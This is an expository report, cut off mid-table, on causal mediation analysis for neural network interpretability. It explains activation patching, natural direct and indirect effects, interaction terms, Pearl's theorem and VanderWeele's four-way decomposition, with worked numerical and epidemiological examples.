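# Interaction terms and the non-additivity of direct and indirect effects through network components

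## What is measured when a component of a network is patched

Causal mediation analysis splits the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that bypasses it. Statisticians and epidemiologists developed it to study treatments and patients. More recently, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, have applied it to networks. There, the cause is a change in the input, the outcome is the resulting change in the output, and the intermediate variable is one component of the network, such as a single neuron. The change that passes through the component is its indirect effect, and the change that bypasses it is the direct effect. The two need not add up to the total effect, because what a component does to the output can depend on what the rest of the network is doing. This discrepancy is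 called interaction.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used the method to find which parts of a language model carry gender bias. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) credits that work with making the method popular.

### The parts of a transformer

The networks studied are nearly always transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. It first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token in the text. Each layer then computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual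 stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far.

Most of what gets added comes from attention heads and neurons. An attention head moves information between positions in the text: it assigns weights to the current token and the ones before it, takes a weighted mixture of something computed from their vectors, and adds that to the vector at the current token. Each layer has several heads working in parallel. After them comes a feedforward block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, which handles each position separately and consists of neurons. If r is the stream entering a layer with twelve heads, the heads turn it into

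z = r + h₁(r) + h₂(r) + … + h₁₂(r)

and the stream leaving the layer is z + MLP(z). Interpretability papers say that heads and neurons "read from" the stream and "write to" it. The words stand for nothing grander than a linear projection on the way in and an addition on the way out. The papers also use "neuron" loosely, for any single coordinate of an activation vector, inside an MLP or not.

Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so information can always get past any given head. The outputs of earlier layers and of the other heads in the same layer travel alongside the head's own output. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls all these routes the component's bypass.

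After the last layer, a normalisation step and a linear map turn the stream into one score per vocabulary token, the token's logit. A function called softmax then exponentiates the logits and rescales them into probabilities. The difference between two logits is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. A difference of 0 means even odds between the two tokens, and a difference of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1.

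This logit difference is the usual measure in experiments on components. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it because components add to the stream, and an addition to the stream is, apart from the normalisation step, an addition to the logit difference. In contrast, adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Taking the difference between two names also cancels out anything that makes names in general more likely. However, a patch that damages the network can lower the score of the wrong answer and so be mistaken for an improvement.

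### The component as a mediator

This report uses the definitions of direct and indirect effects from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), which is also the source of the standard example. A drug gives some patients a headache, and they take aspirin for it. The aspirin may act on the disease itself, or strengthen or weaken the action of the drug. Aspirin is then a mediator, because part of the drug's effect on the disease comes through the aspirin.

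Suppose the manufacturer can reformulate the drug so that it no longer causes headaches, and wants to know whether it would still work. The natural direct effect measures this. It is the difference in outcome between giving every patient the drug, while keeping each one's aspirin at the amount they would have taken without it, and giving no treatment. The effect is called "natural" because the mediator stays at each patient's own level instead of one the experimenter picked. A single fixed dose would not work, because people also take aspirin for other reasons and in different amounts. The natural indirect effect is the difference in outcome between withholding the drug, while having each patient take as much aspirin as they would have taken on it, and giving no treatment. Any change must come from the extra aspirin.

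Vig and colleagues studied a neuron in the role of the aspirin. Their baseline prompt was "The nurse said that", which GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, continues with "she" about 22.4% of the time and with "he" about 3.1%. When they changed the prompt to "The man said that", the figures became 2.4% for "she" and 31.5% for "he". Their outcome was the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she", which rose from about 0.14 to about 13.1. On the logit-difference scale, this is a rise from roughly −2.0 to 2.6, a total effect of about 4.6. Some of this effect passes through any one neuron at the position of the profession word, and some bypasses it. They ran this comparison over 17 sentence templates and 169 professions.

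### Patching and the four runs

Patching makes such a split possible. The experimenter runs the network on one prompt and stores the component's activation, then runs it on the other prompt and replaces the component's own activation with the stored one. The later layers compute as usual on the input they now receive. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, list causal tracing and interchange intervention among the other names for patching.

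The baseline prompt is x* and the changed prompt is x. The component takes the values M(x*) and M(x) on these prompts, and Y is the output measure. Y(x, M(x*)) is the output when the network runs on the changed prompt while the component keeps its baseline value. Each prompt can be combined with each component value, which gives four possible runs.

| Run | Prompt | Component's value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
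| Ordinary run, baseline prompt | x* | from x* | Y(x*, M(x*)) |
| Removal patch ("noising") | x | from x* | Y(x, M(x*)) |
| Restoration patch ("denoising") | x* | from x | Y(x*, M(x)) |
| Ordinary run, changed prompt | x | from x | Y(x, M(x)) |

Four effects are differences between these outputs, and all of them describe the move from x* to x:

- Total effect: TE = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*))
- Natural direct effect: NDE = Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x*))
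- Natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*))
- Total indirect effect: TIE = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*))

In the nurse example, the NDE compares the ordinary run on "The nurse said that" with a run on "The man said that" in which the neuron keeps its nurse value. The NIE compares the same ordinary run with a run on "The nurse said that" in which only the neuron is set to the value it takes for "man". The TIE is how much of the full response to "man" disappears when the neuron is set back to its nurse value. Both the NIE and the TIE can reasonably be called the effect "through" the neuron, but the rest of the network receives "nurse" as input in the NIE and "man" in the TIE.

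The names of these effects vary across the literature. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call Pearl's NIE the pure indirect effect and use "NIE" for what this report calls the TIE, partly because removal patches are the more common experiment. The survey by Mueller and colleagues has a single formula for "the indirect effect", the output with the component at its natural value minus the output with a substitute value. This formula gives the TIE when it is applied on the changed prompt with a substitute from the baseline, and the NIE with its sign reversed when it is applied on the baseline prompt with a substitute from the changed one.

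The measured effect of patching a component also includes the computation of other components. The component's activation on x depends on what earlier layers computed from x, so a restoration patch late in the network can recover behaviour that components far upstream produced. Later heads and neurons then respond to the patched value, and their responses count towards the effect.

The choice of prompts limits which effects patching can detect. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" picks out components that process the landmark, while patching between the first prompt and its Italian translation picks out components that process the language. A component that takes the same value on both prompts has an indirect effect of zero, however much it contributes to the answer. Cruder interventions set a component to zero or to its average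 over many prompts. These values generally differ from the component's value on either x* or x, so the four runs above no longer describe the experiment.

### Why one prompt pair is enough

In a clinical trial, even the two ordinary outcomes cannot both be observed for a single patient, who either took the drug or did not. Randomising patients into two groups makes it possible to estimate the average total effect, but it does not help with the crossed cases. To observe a treated patient at his or her untreated level of aspirin, a doctor would first have to know that level. Pearl, following James Robins and Sander Greenland, points out that this means testing the same people twice, with and without the drug. Someone who has had the treatment is no longer an untreated patient. Researchers therefore have to infer natural effects from assumptions about how the counterfactual outcomes relate to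 one another. *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models* (2020) explains that no experiment on the variables in question could confirm the usual assumptions, even in principle.

None of this applies to a network with fixed weights. It retains nothing from one prompt to the next, and as Vig and colleagues note, the experimenter can produce its output under any intervention. Two ordinary runs give M(x*) and M(x), and each component takes two more. GPT-2 small has 144 heads (12 layers of 12), so measuring all of them takes 290 runs per prompt pair. The effects are computed, not estimated, so if direct and indirect effects fail to add up for a given pair, neither sampling error nor a hidden confounder is the cause.

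The crossed runs put the network into a state that actual prompts may never produce, with one component responding to one sentence and everything else to another. This does not make the measurements uncertain, but it is a reason to be careful about what they imply for the network's ordinary behaviour.

### The indirect-object task

Much of the evidence on interaction comes from one simple grammatical task. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", a reader expects "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject, who has already appeared twice. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated sentences of this type from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and traced GPT-2 small's handling of them to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Across 100,000 examples, the model scored the indirect object above the subject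 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. The mean probability of the correct name was only 49%, because other continuations compete with both names.

Patching requires a baseline prompt for each such sentence, and two kinds are in common use. Wang and colleagues kept the template but used three unrelated names, as in "Alice and Bob went to the store; Charlie gave a drink to". No name repeats, so there is no indirect object to find, and neither Mary nor John appears. The logit difference between Mary and John should then be close to zero, and the total effect should be close to the logit difference on the original sentence.

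Zhang and Nanda instead replace the second mention of the subject with the other name, which gives "Mary and John went to the store; Mary gave a drink to". This is a sentence of the same type with the opposite answer. Mary minus John should now average about −3.56, which makes the total effect roughly 7, twice as large as with unrelated names. Because the swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, a head that only detects that some name has occurred twice gives the same output on both prompts, and its indirect effect is zero. The same head can show an effect when the baseline has three unrelated names.

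Now take a sentence pair of the first kind, with unrelated names in the baseline, and a single attention head. The numbers are invented, but of a realistic size. On the baseline prompt the logit difference is 0.2, which is nearly even odds. On the changed prompt, with the head held at its baseline value, it is 1.4. On the baseline prompt, with the head's value from the changed prompt, it is 0.5. On the changed prompt with nothing patched it is 3.2, or about 25 to 1 in favour of Mary. So:

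- TE = 3.2 − 0.2 = 3.0
- NDE = 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2
- NIE = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3
- TIE = 3.2 − 1.4 = 1.8

Changing the prompt for everything except the head moves the output by 1.2. Changing it for the head alone moves the output by 0.3. These two effects sum to 1.5, but the total effect is 3.0.

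## Why direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total

The missing 1.5 arises because the head and the rest of the network do something together that neither does alone. If they acted independently, one could stack their separate effects on the baseline output and so predict the output on the changed prompt: 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.7. The actual output is 3.2. The mediated interaction, INT, is the actual output minus this prediction:

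INT = Y(x, M(x)) − [Y(x*, M(x*)) + NDE + NIE]

The NDE and the NIE are both differences from the baseline output. Writing them out and cancelling leaves an expression in the four runs alone:

INT = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x)) + Y(x*, M(x*))

For the example head this is 3.2 − 1.4 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.5. Rearranging the definition splits the total effect into three parts:

TE = NDE + NIE + INT

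Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove this for transformers by the same cancellation. It holds for any network, component and pair of prompts, however nonlinear the network, because it follows from arithmetic on four numbers. No experiment could therefore refute it, but an experiment can measure the size and sign of INT for a particular component.

It helps to lay the four outputs out as a square, with the differences along the edges.

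| | Head's value from x* | Head's value from x | Effect of changing the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt x* | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 (NIE) |
| Prompt x | 1.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 (TIE) |
| Effect of changing the prompt | 1.2 (NDE) | 2.7 | 1.5 (INT) |

There are two ways to compute the 1.5 in the corner. Changing the head has an effect of 0.3 on the baseline prompt and 1.8 on the changed one, a difference of 1.5. Changing the prompt has an effect of 1.2 when the head keeps its old value and 2.7 when it has the new one, also a difference of 1.5. INT therefore measures both how much the head's effect depends on its surroundings and how much the effect of the surroundings depends on the head, and the four runs give no basis for assigning it to either one. The last column also shows that TIE = NIE + INT, so the effect measured by a removal patch includes the whole interaction, while the effect measured by a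 restoration patch includes none of it.

The size of INT also depends on the output measure. On the logit scale, the interaction accounted for half of the total effect. Converting the same four logit differences into odds of Mary against John gives about 1.2, 4.1, 1.6 and 24.5, and the interaction accounts for 20 of a total effect of 23, or 86%. Converting them into probabilities, counting only the two names, gives 0.55, 0.80, 0.62 and 0.96, and the share falls to 21%. The network's computation is the same in all three cases. Vig and colleagues express every effect as a proportional change in a ratio of probabilities, and on that scale even independent contributions interact. If the prompt alone doubles the ratio, a neuron alone triples it, and both together multiply it by six, the effects add exactly on a log scale. But the proportional changes are +1, +2 and +5, which leaves an interaction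 of 2.

### AND and OR

The extreme cases are easiest to see with binary variables. Suppose the component and its bypass are both 0 on the baseline prompt and 1 on the changed prompt. An AND arrangement outputs 1 only if both are 1, while an OR arrangement outputs 1 if at least one is.

| | Y(x*, M(x*)) | Y(x, M(x*)) | Y(x*, M(x)) | Y(x, M(x)) | NDE | NIE | TE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
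| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

With AND, the direct and indirect effects are both zero and the total effect is 1. All of the effect is interaction. Pearl described a patient of this kind in 2001, one who takes aspirin only when treated with the drug, and for whom the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. Give this patient the drug while keeping aspirin at its untreated level, which is none, and nothing happens, so the natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin does nothing for the disease by itself, the natural indirect effect is zero too. Yet the patient recovers when treated. (A doctor who fixed the aspirin at some nonzero dose would see the drug work. That is the controlled direct effect, which depends on the dose chosen.)

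With OR, the component and the bypass can each produce the full output on their own. Their effects sum to 2, twice the total effect, and an interaction of −1 corrects the double counting. A negative INT therefore means that, on the changed prompt, the rest of the network would produce part of the effect that the component has on the baseline prompt, even without the component.

Real components fall somewhere between these cases, and the sign of INT alone does not identify the arrangement. For example, a component might lower the output by 1 on its own, while the changed prompt raises it by 1 and also removes the component's effect. The four outputs, in the order of the table, are then 0, 1, −1 and 1. INT is again +1, even though the component and the bypass are hardly working together to produce the answer.

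Averaging can also hide interaction. Each effect is a difference between outputs, so the decomposition still holds when averaged over many prompt pairs, and researchers usually report these averages. Suppose a component stands in an AND relation to its bypass on half the pairs and in an OR relation on the other half. The mean NDE and mean NIE are both 0.5, and the mean TE is 1. The averages add up, although the interaction on every pair is as large in magnitude as the total effect.

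### Pearl's theorem

Pearl's 2001 paper has no interaction term. It closes the gap by running the change backwards. Write NIE(x→x*) for the natural indirect effect of going from the changed prompt to the baseline prompt, and likewise for the other effects. Pearl's Theorem 3 then has two halves:

TE(x*→x) = NDE(x*→x) − NIE(x→x*)

TE(x*→x) = NIE(x*→x) − NDE(x→x*)

The total effect is thus a difference between two effects, one of the change itself and one of its reversal. Pearl concedes that the relationships look strange, but the proof takes only a few lines. For the reverse change the starting point is x, so the reverse indirect effect keeps the prompt at x and moves the component from M(x) to M(x*):

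NIE(x→x*) = Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x, M(x))

Subtract this from the forward direct effect, and Y(x, M(x*)) cancels:

[Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x*))] − [Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x, M(x))] = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*)) = TE

The other half works the same way. The reverse direct effect moves the prompt from x to x* while the component keeps its value from x:

NDE(x→x*) = Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x))

Subtract this from the forward indirect effect, and Y(x*, M(x)) cancels:

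[Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*))] − [Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x))] = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*)) = TE

In the example, the reverse indirect effect is 1.4 − 3.2 = −1.8, and subtracting it from the direct effect gives the total effect, 1.2 − (−1.8) = 3.0. The reverse direct effect is 0.5 − 3.2 = −2.7, and subtracting it from the indirect effect gives the same total, 0.3 − (−2.7) = 3.0.

Two paths lead from the top left corner of the square (0.2) to the bottom right (3.2). Changing the prompt and then the head contributes 1.2 and then 1.8. Changing the head and then the prompt contributes 0.3 and then 2.7. Each path adds up to the total effect of 3.0. The NDE (1.2) and the NIE (0.3) are only the first steps of the two paths, so there is no reason for their sum to equal the total.

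Reversing a change flips the sign of the total effect without changing its size, because the total effect compares the same two ordinary runs in both directions. The direct and indirect effects need not behave this way. For the forward indirect effect, we set the head to its new value while the rest of the model processes the baseline prompt. For the reverse indirect effect, we return the head to its baseline value while the rest of the model processes the changed prompt. The head moves between the same two values each time, but the change can have a different effect because the rest of the model is in a different state. Similarly, if a cheque needs two signatures, adding one to a blank cheque does not make it valid, but removing one from a completed cheque makes it invalid.

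The forward and reverse indirect effects of the example head are 0.3 and −1.8, which sum to −1.5, or −INT. This holds for any component, so one could define the interaction by how far the indirect effect is from simply changing sign when the two prompts are swapped. Swapping the prompts flips the sign of the total effect but not of INT, because it only exchanges INT's positive terms with each other and its negative terms with each other. As a result, an AND in one direction is an OR in the other. If both inputs to an AND start at 1, switching off either one takes the output to 0. The direct and indirect effects of the reverse change are then −1 each and sum to −2, which overshoots the total of −1, whereas in the forward direction they fall short of the total. Whether a component and its bypass "cooperate" or "duplicate each other" therefore depends on the choice of baseline.

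### When plain addition is correct

The rule that direct and indirect effects sum to the total comes from linear models, where it holds. Suppose x is a number, such as a dose, and the outcome is Y = a + b·x + c·m, where m is the mediator. Pearl explains that in a linear system the effect of a change is proportional to x − x*, so the reverse change has an equal and opposite effect. The term −NIE(x→x*) in the theorem then equals NIE(x*→x), and the theorem reduces to TE = NDE + NIE.

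Direct and indirect effects can add up to the total without full linearity. In *The Mediation Formula*, Pearl (2011) works through a case where the outcome is linear but the mediator is a yes-or-no variable that responds to x in an arbitrary nonlinear way, and the effects still add. A component can therefore compute something complicated from the prompt without creating any interaction. Additivity depends on how the output combines the component's value with everything else.

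Interaction appears once the outcome includes a product of the two:

Y = a + b·x + c·m + d·x·m

In the formula for INT the first three terms cancel, and what remains is

INT = d · (x − x*) · (M(x) − M(x*))

Pearl derives a version of this for a unit change in x and a mediator that is linear in x, and calls the resulting product the "culprit" for non-additivity. An interaction exists only if the outcome contains a product term and changing the prompt changes both what the bypass carries and the component's value. A component that takes the same value on both prompts has no interaction, even if its value multiplies everything else in the network.

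For decades, social scientists had two standard ways to estimate an indirect effect with regression. They could subtract the direct effect from the total effect, or multiply the treatment's effect on the mediator by the mediator's effect on the outcome. The two methods give the same answer in linear models but conflict in nonlinear ones, and researchers long disagreed about which was correct. Pearl's resolution is that they estimate different quantities. Subtraction aims to estimate TE − NDE, the part of the total effect that would be lost if one disabled the path through the mediator. Multiplication aims to estimate the NIE, the effect that would remain if one disabled the direct path.

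### Sufficient and necessary shares

These two quantities give two different answers to the question of how much of an effect is due to a component. Divided by the total effect, they are

sufficient share = NIE / TE

necessary share = 1 − NDE / TE

The sufficient share is the fraction of the total effect that changing the mediator alone would produce. The necessary share is the fraction that would vanish if the mediator did not change. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, describes the same distinction as the part of the response explained by mediation and the part owed to mediation. For the example head, the sufficient share is 0.3/3.0 = 10% and the necessary share is 1 − 1.2/3.0 = 60%. The difference, 50%, is INT/TE.

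Pearl illustrates the gap with a drug that raises the level of an enzyme. The cure rates are invented:

| | Enzyme absent | Enzyme present | Patients with the enzyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 20% cured | 30% cured | 40% |
| Drug | 40% cured | 80% cured | 75% |

The drug raises the overall cure rate from 24% to 70%, so the total effect is 46 percentage points. The direct effect is 32 points, the gain if patients received the drug but kept the enzyme levels they would have had without it. The indirect effect is the gain if patients received no drug but the share with the enzyme still rose from 40% to 75%. The enzyme raises the cure rate of untreated patients by only 10 points, so this gain is 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 points. The remaining 10.5 points come from the interaction between the drug and the enzyme. A substitute that only raised the enzyme would produce about 7% of the total effect (the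 sufficient share), while a version of the drug that did not change enzyme levels would lose about 30% of it (the necessary share). Pearl concludes that the enzyme works more as a catalyst for the drug than as a cure.

The necessary share of the mediator and the necessary share of the direct path can add up to more than 100%. In the head example they are 60% and 90%, the latter being 1 − NIE/TE. The part of the effect that requires both the head and its bypass disappears when either is missing, so both shares include it. For the same reason, neither kind of share can divide the credit for an output among components. The shares can also exceed 100% or fall below zero when effects have opposite signs, and they are undefined when the total effect is zero.

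In a second model of Pearl's, which of the two shares is larger depends on a constant, even though each path's contribution stays the same. The outcome occurs if a weighted sum of treatment and mediator, plus the constant and random noise, exceeds zero. The direct path contributes 0.5 to the sum and the mediated path 0.25, so conventional analysis would report one third of the effect as mediated, whatever the constant. Under Pearl's formulas, the shares change with the constant. When it is −2, the outcome is rare to begin with and either path alone rarely carries the sum past zero. The model is then closer to AND, with a sufficient share of 28% and a necessary share of 39%. When the constant is +2, the outcome is already likely and either path alone is often enough, so the model is closer to OR, with a sufficient share of 40% and a necessary share of 27%.

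Reversing the change also swaps the two shares, so the necessary share in one direction is the sufficient share in the other. Going from the changed prompt back to the baseline, the example head has an indirect effect of −1.8 out of a total of −3.0, so its sufficient share is 60%. Its direct effect is −2.7, so its necessary share is 10%.

### What each patch direction tests

A restoration patch measures the NIE, so dividing its result by the total effect gives the sufficient share. A removal patch measures the TIE, which equals TE − NDE, so dividing its result by the total effect gives the necessary share. Heimersheim and Nanda reach the same interpretation from experimental practice. They explain that denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. They warn that the two directions are not symmetric and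 that neither result implies the other.

They illustrate this with a small circuit in which a component C combines two others, A and B, and only C feeds the output. If C computes A AND B, restoring A or B alone on the baseline prompt does nothing, because the other still has its baseline value. Restoring C is the only single patch that brings the behaviour back. Removal patches find all three components, since resetting any of them breaks the behaviour. If C computes A OR B, restoring any of the three works, but resetting A or B alone changes nothing because the other is enough to activate C. (They twice write "denoising" in the OR example where the logic requires "noising".) An experimenter using only removal patches would therefore miss A and B in the OR circuit, and one using only restoration patches would miss them in the AND circuit.

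These are the two cases in the 0/1 table, with A as the component and B as its bypass. AND gives an NIE of 0 and a TIE of 1, and OR gives an NIE of 1 and a TIE of 0. A zero from one patch direction is therefore weak evidence that a component is uninvolved. Zeros from both directions are strong evidence, but only about the component's role in the difference between the two prompts.

Another of Heimersheim and Nanda's made-up circuits completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a higher score for "Prize". The baseline prompt consists of random words. Resetting the head's output breaks the behaviour, but restoring it on the random prompt has no effect, because the word "Peace", which reaches the neuron through the residual stream, not the head, is still missing.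 The head therefore has a necessary share of 100% and a sufficient share of zero, as in the AND case. The neuron has 100% of both. Once it has its value from "Nobel Peace", nothing else affects the output, so the direct effect and the interaction are both zero.

Intermediate cases look like weakened versions of these. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads as imperfect OR gates. These heads do little in normal operation but take over when an experimenter disables another head. In a measurement they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. A removal patch would then show only the remaining 30%, so treating that figure as the disabled head's full contribution would underestimate it by a factor of about three.

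### One name, two contrasts

Papers differ on which contrast they call "the indirect effect", so results that look contradictory may differ only in terminology. In 1992, Robins and Greenland distinguished a "pure" indirect effect, measured by changing the mediator while the treatment stays at its baseline, from a "total" indirect effect, measured by changing the mediator while the treatment is in place. Pearl's natural indirect effect is the pure one, but the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele later used the same name for the total one. Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow VanderWeele, while Vig and colleagues follow Pearl.

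In *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022) noticed the discrepancy and deliberately departed from Vig and colleagues. They studied whether models understand that "Mia and Lin laughed" implies "Mia laughed", while "Mia and Lin pushed a rock" may mean only that they pushed it together. Their intervention swaps one kind of verb phrase for the other, and their NIE compares the model's output after the swap with its output when a neuron or group of neurons keeps its pre-swap value. This is a removal patch, so their NIE is a total indirect effect.

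| Authors | Name for Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*)) (restoration patch) | Name for Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*)) (removal patch) |
|---|---|---|
| Robins and Greenland | pure indirect effect | total indirect effect |
| Pearl | natural indirect effect (NIE) | TE − NDE, or minus the reverse NIE |
| VanderWeele | pure indirect effect | natural indirect effect |
| Vig and colleagues | indirect effect | no separate name |
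| Ban and colleagues | pure indirect effect | natural indirect effect (NIE) |
| Vaidvanathan and colleagues | pure indirect effect (PIE) | natural indirect effect (NIE) |

Usage is more consistent for the direct effect, which in all of these papers is the effect of changing the prompt while the component keeps its baseline value, whether they call it natural, pure or simply direct. The remaining edge of the square, the effect of changing the prompt when the component already has its new value, is 2.7 in the example. Some of the epidemiological literature calls this the "total direct effect".

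Whether additivity is an empirical finding depends on which indirect effect "NIE" refers to. If it means the total indirect effect, then TE = NDE + NIE always holds by definition, for an AND as much as for an OR, because the NIE already includes the interaction. Ban and colleagues chose their definitions to guarantee this, and they regard the pure definition's lack of a guarantee as a potential shortcoming for studying neural networks. One can also see the lack of a guarantee as an advantage, because additivity is then a result that could have come out otherwise. Vig and colleagues used the pure definition, so they had reason to call it surprising that the total effect in their models was roughly the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

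Pearl objects to defining the indirect effect as TE − NDE for a related reason. This definition guarantees additivity, so the resulting effect is redundant, because anyone who knows the total and direct effects already knows it. It also describes a different transition from the other two, which makes it hard to compare the mediated and unmediated paths under the same conditions. In the example, comparing 1.8 with 1.2 suggests that the head matters more than its bypass, but the 1.8 includes all of the interaction and the 1.2 includes none of it. When both are measured from the baseline, the head's effect is 0.3 and the bypass's is 1.2. The TIE is still the right quantity for predicting what happens when someone disables a component on a prompt that the network normally handles well, but it is a mistake to treat it as the component's own contribution.

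Even careful researchers can confuse the two readings. Ban and colleagues report that in two of their models, DeBERTa-v2-xlarge and RoBERTa-large, the top 1% of neurons are "sufficient to achieve the full total effect". But they reset those neurons and found that the effect of the swap disappeared, which shows that the neurons are necessary. Only a restoration patch could show whether the same neurons can produce the effect by themselves while the rest of the network still processes the original sentence.

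## The four-way decomposition of an effect through one component

The mediated interaction measures what the mediator and everything else do when they change together. Interaction can also occur where the mediator does not change at all. In Pearl's enzyme example, 40% of patients have the enzyme even without the drug, and the drug does more for them than for patients who lack it. Their enzyme level stays the same, so this extra benefit belongs to the natural direct effect, and anyone who takes "direct" to mean "nothing to do with the enzyme" will misread it. In 2014 VanderWeele published a decomposition that separates it out:

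TE = CDE + INTref + INT + NIE

The controlled direct effect, CDE, is the effect of the treatment when the mediator is set to the same chosen value for everyone, for instance when no patient has the enzyme. The reference interaction, INTref, is the natural direct effect minus the CDE. The other two parts are the mediated interaction and the natural indirect effect from the previous section, which VanderWeele writes as INTmed and PIE.

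### The four parts

The formulas are simplest when treatment and mediator are both yes-or-no variables. Write Y(1,0) for a person's outcome with the treatment and without the mediator, and likewise for the other three combinations. M(0) is 1 if the person has the mediator when untreated and 0 if not, and M(1) is the same for the treated state. The extra effect of having both treatment and mediator, beyond the sum of their separate effects, is

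Δ = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)

Because M is either 0 or 1, the person's outcome under treatment is Y(1,0) + [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)] · M(1), and the untreated outcome is Y(0,0) + [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)] · M(0). Subtract one from the other, replace Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) with Δ + Y(0,1) − Y(0,0), and split Δ · M(1) into Δ · M(0) and Δ · [M(1) − M(0)]. Four terms remain:

- CDE = Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)
- INTref = Δ · M(0)
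- INT = Δ · [M(1) − M(0)]
- NIE = [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)] · [M(1) − M(0)]

The multipliers show which mechanisms each part requires. The CDE has no multiplier, so it requires neither mediation nor interaction. INTref requires interaction but not mediation, because the mediator must be present but the treatment need not cause it. INT requires both. The NIE requires only mediation, because the mediator affects the outcome even in untreated people.

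In Pearl's enzyme example, the four cure rates give Δ = 80 − 40 − 30 + 20 = 30 percentage points. If the drug never removes the enzyme from anyone, then of every 100 patients, 40 have it with or without the drug, 35 acquire it from the drug and 25 never have it.

| Part | Who benefits | Gain per person | Contribution to the cure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDE | all 100 patients | 20 points | 20 points |
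| INTref | the 40 who have the enzyme regardless | 30 points | 12 points |
| INT | the 35 who acquire it | 30 points | 10.5 points |
| NIE | the same 35 | 10 points | 3.5 points |

The total is 46 points, as before, and the natural direct effect of 32 points is the sum of 20 and 12. If a doctor prescribed the drug with a second medicine that destroyed the enzyme, the drug would raise the cure rate by only 20 points.

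### Genes, smoking and lung cancer

VanderWeele illustrated the decomposition with a genetic variant on chromosome 15. Carriers get lung cancer more often and tend to smoke more, and researchers had disagreed about whether the variant raises cancer risk directly or through smoking. The data came from 1836 people with lung cancer and 1452 controls in a study at Massachusetts General Hospital. The analysis compared people with two copies of the risk version to people with none. The mediator was cigarettes per day, and the analysis adjusted for sex, age, education and how long people had smoked.

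Two copies multiplied the risk by about 1.77, so the excess relative risk, the part above 1, was about 0.77. With zero smoking as the reference value, this excess splits as follows.

| Part | Excess relative risk | 95% confidence interval | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDE | 0.30 | −0.19 to 0.79 | 39% |
| INTref | 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.73 | 55% |
| INT | 0.034 | −0.02 to 0.09 | 4% |
| NIE | 0.014 | −0.01 to 0.04 | 2% |

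A plain split into direct and indirect effects would have given 94% direct and 6% indirect. More than half of that "direct" effect, 0.42 out of 0.72, arises only because carriers smoke, yet most readers would have concluded that cigarettes have little to do with how the variant causes cancer. The variant raises risk much more by making smoking more dangerous than by making people smoke more. Stopping the variant from changing how much people smoke would remove about 6% of the excess risk, but if nobody smoked, about 61% would disappear.

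The estimates are rough. The interval for the CDE includes zero, so the data are compatible with the variant having no effect in people who do not smoke. Large meta-analyses found no association between the variant and lung cancer among people who had never smoked. Cigarettes per day is also an imperfect measure of smoking. If the variant made people inhale more deeply, for example, the analysis would count the resulting harm as direct.

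### Six runs for an attention head

An enzyme is present or absent, and a person can smoke zero cigarettes. An attention head's output is a vector that always has some value, so "absent" has no obvious meaning. The general form of the decomposition replaces it with a reference value m0, which the experimenter chooses. VanderWeele's general formulas are sums over every value the mediator could take. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* rewrites the interaction terms as plain differences between outcomes. This suits a network, where each outcome is the output of one run:

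- CDE(m0) = Y(x, m0) − Y(x*, m0)
- INTref(m0) = Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x*)) − Y(x, m0) + Y(x*, m0)

INTref(m0) is NDE − CDE(m0), and the formulas for INT and the NIE are unchanged. Computing all four terms takes six runs, the four from before plus one on each prompt with the head set to m0. For all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this takes 578 runs per prompt pair instead of 290.

Suppose m0 is zero for the example head, so that the head adds nothing to the residual stream. The logit difference might then be 0.1 on the baseline prompt and 0.9 on the changed one.

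| | Head set to zero | Head's value from x* | Head's value from x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt x* | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
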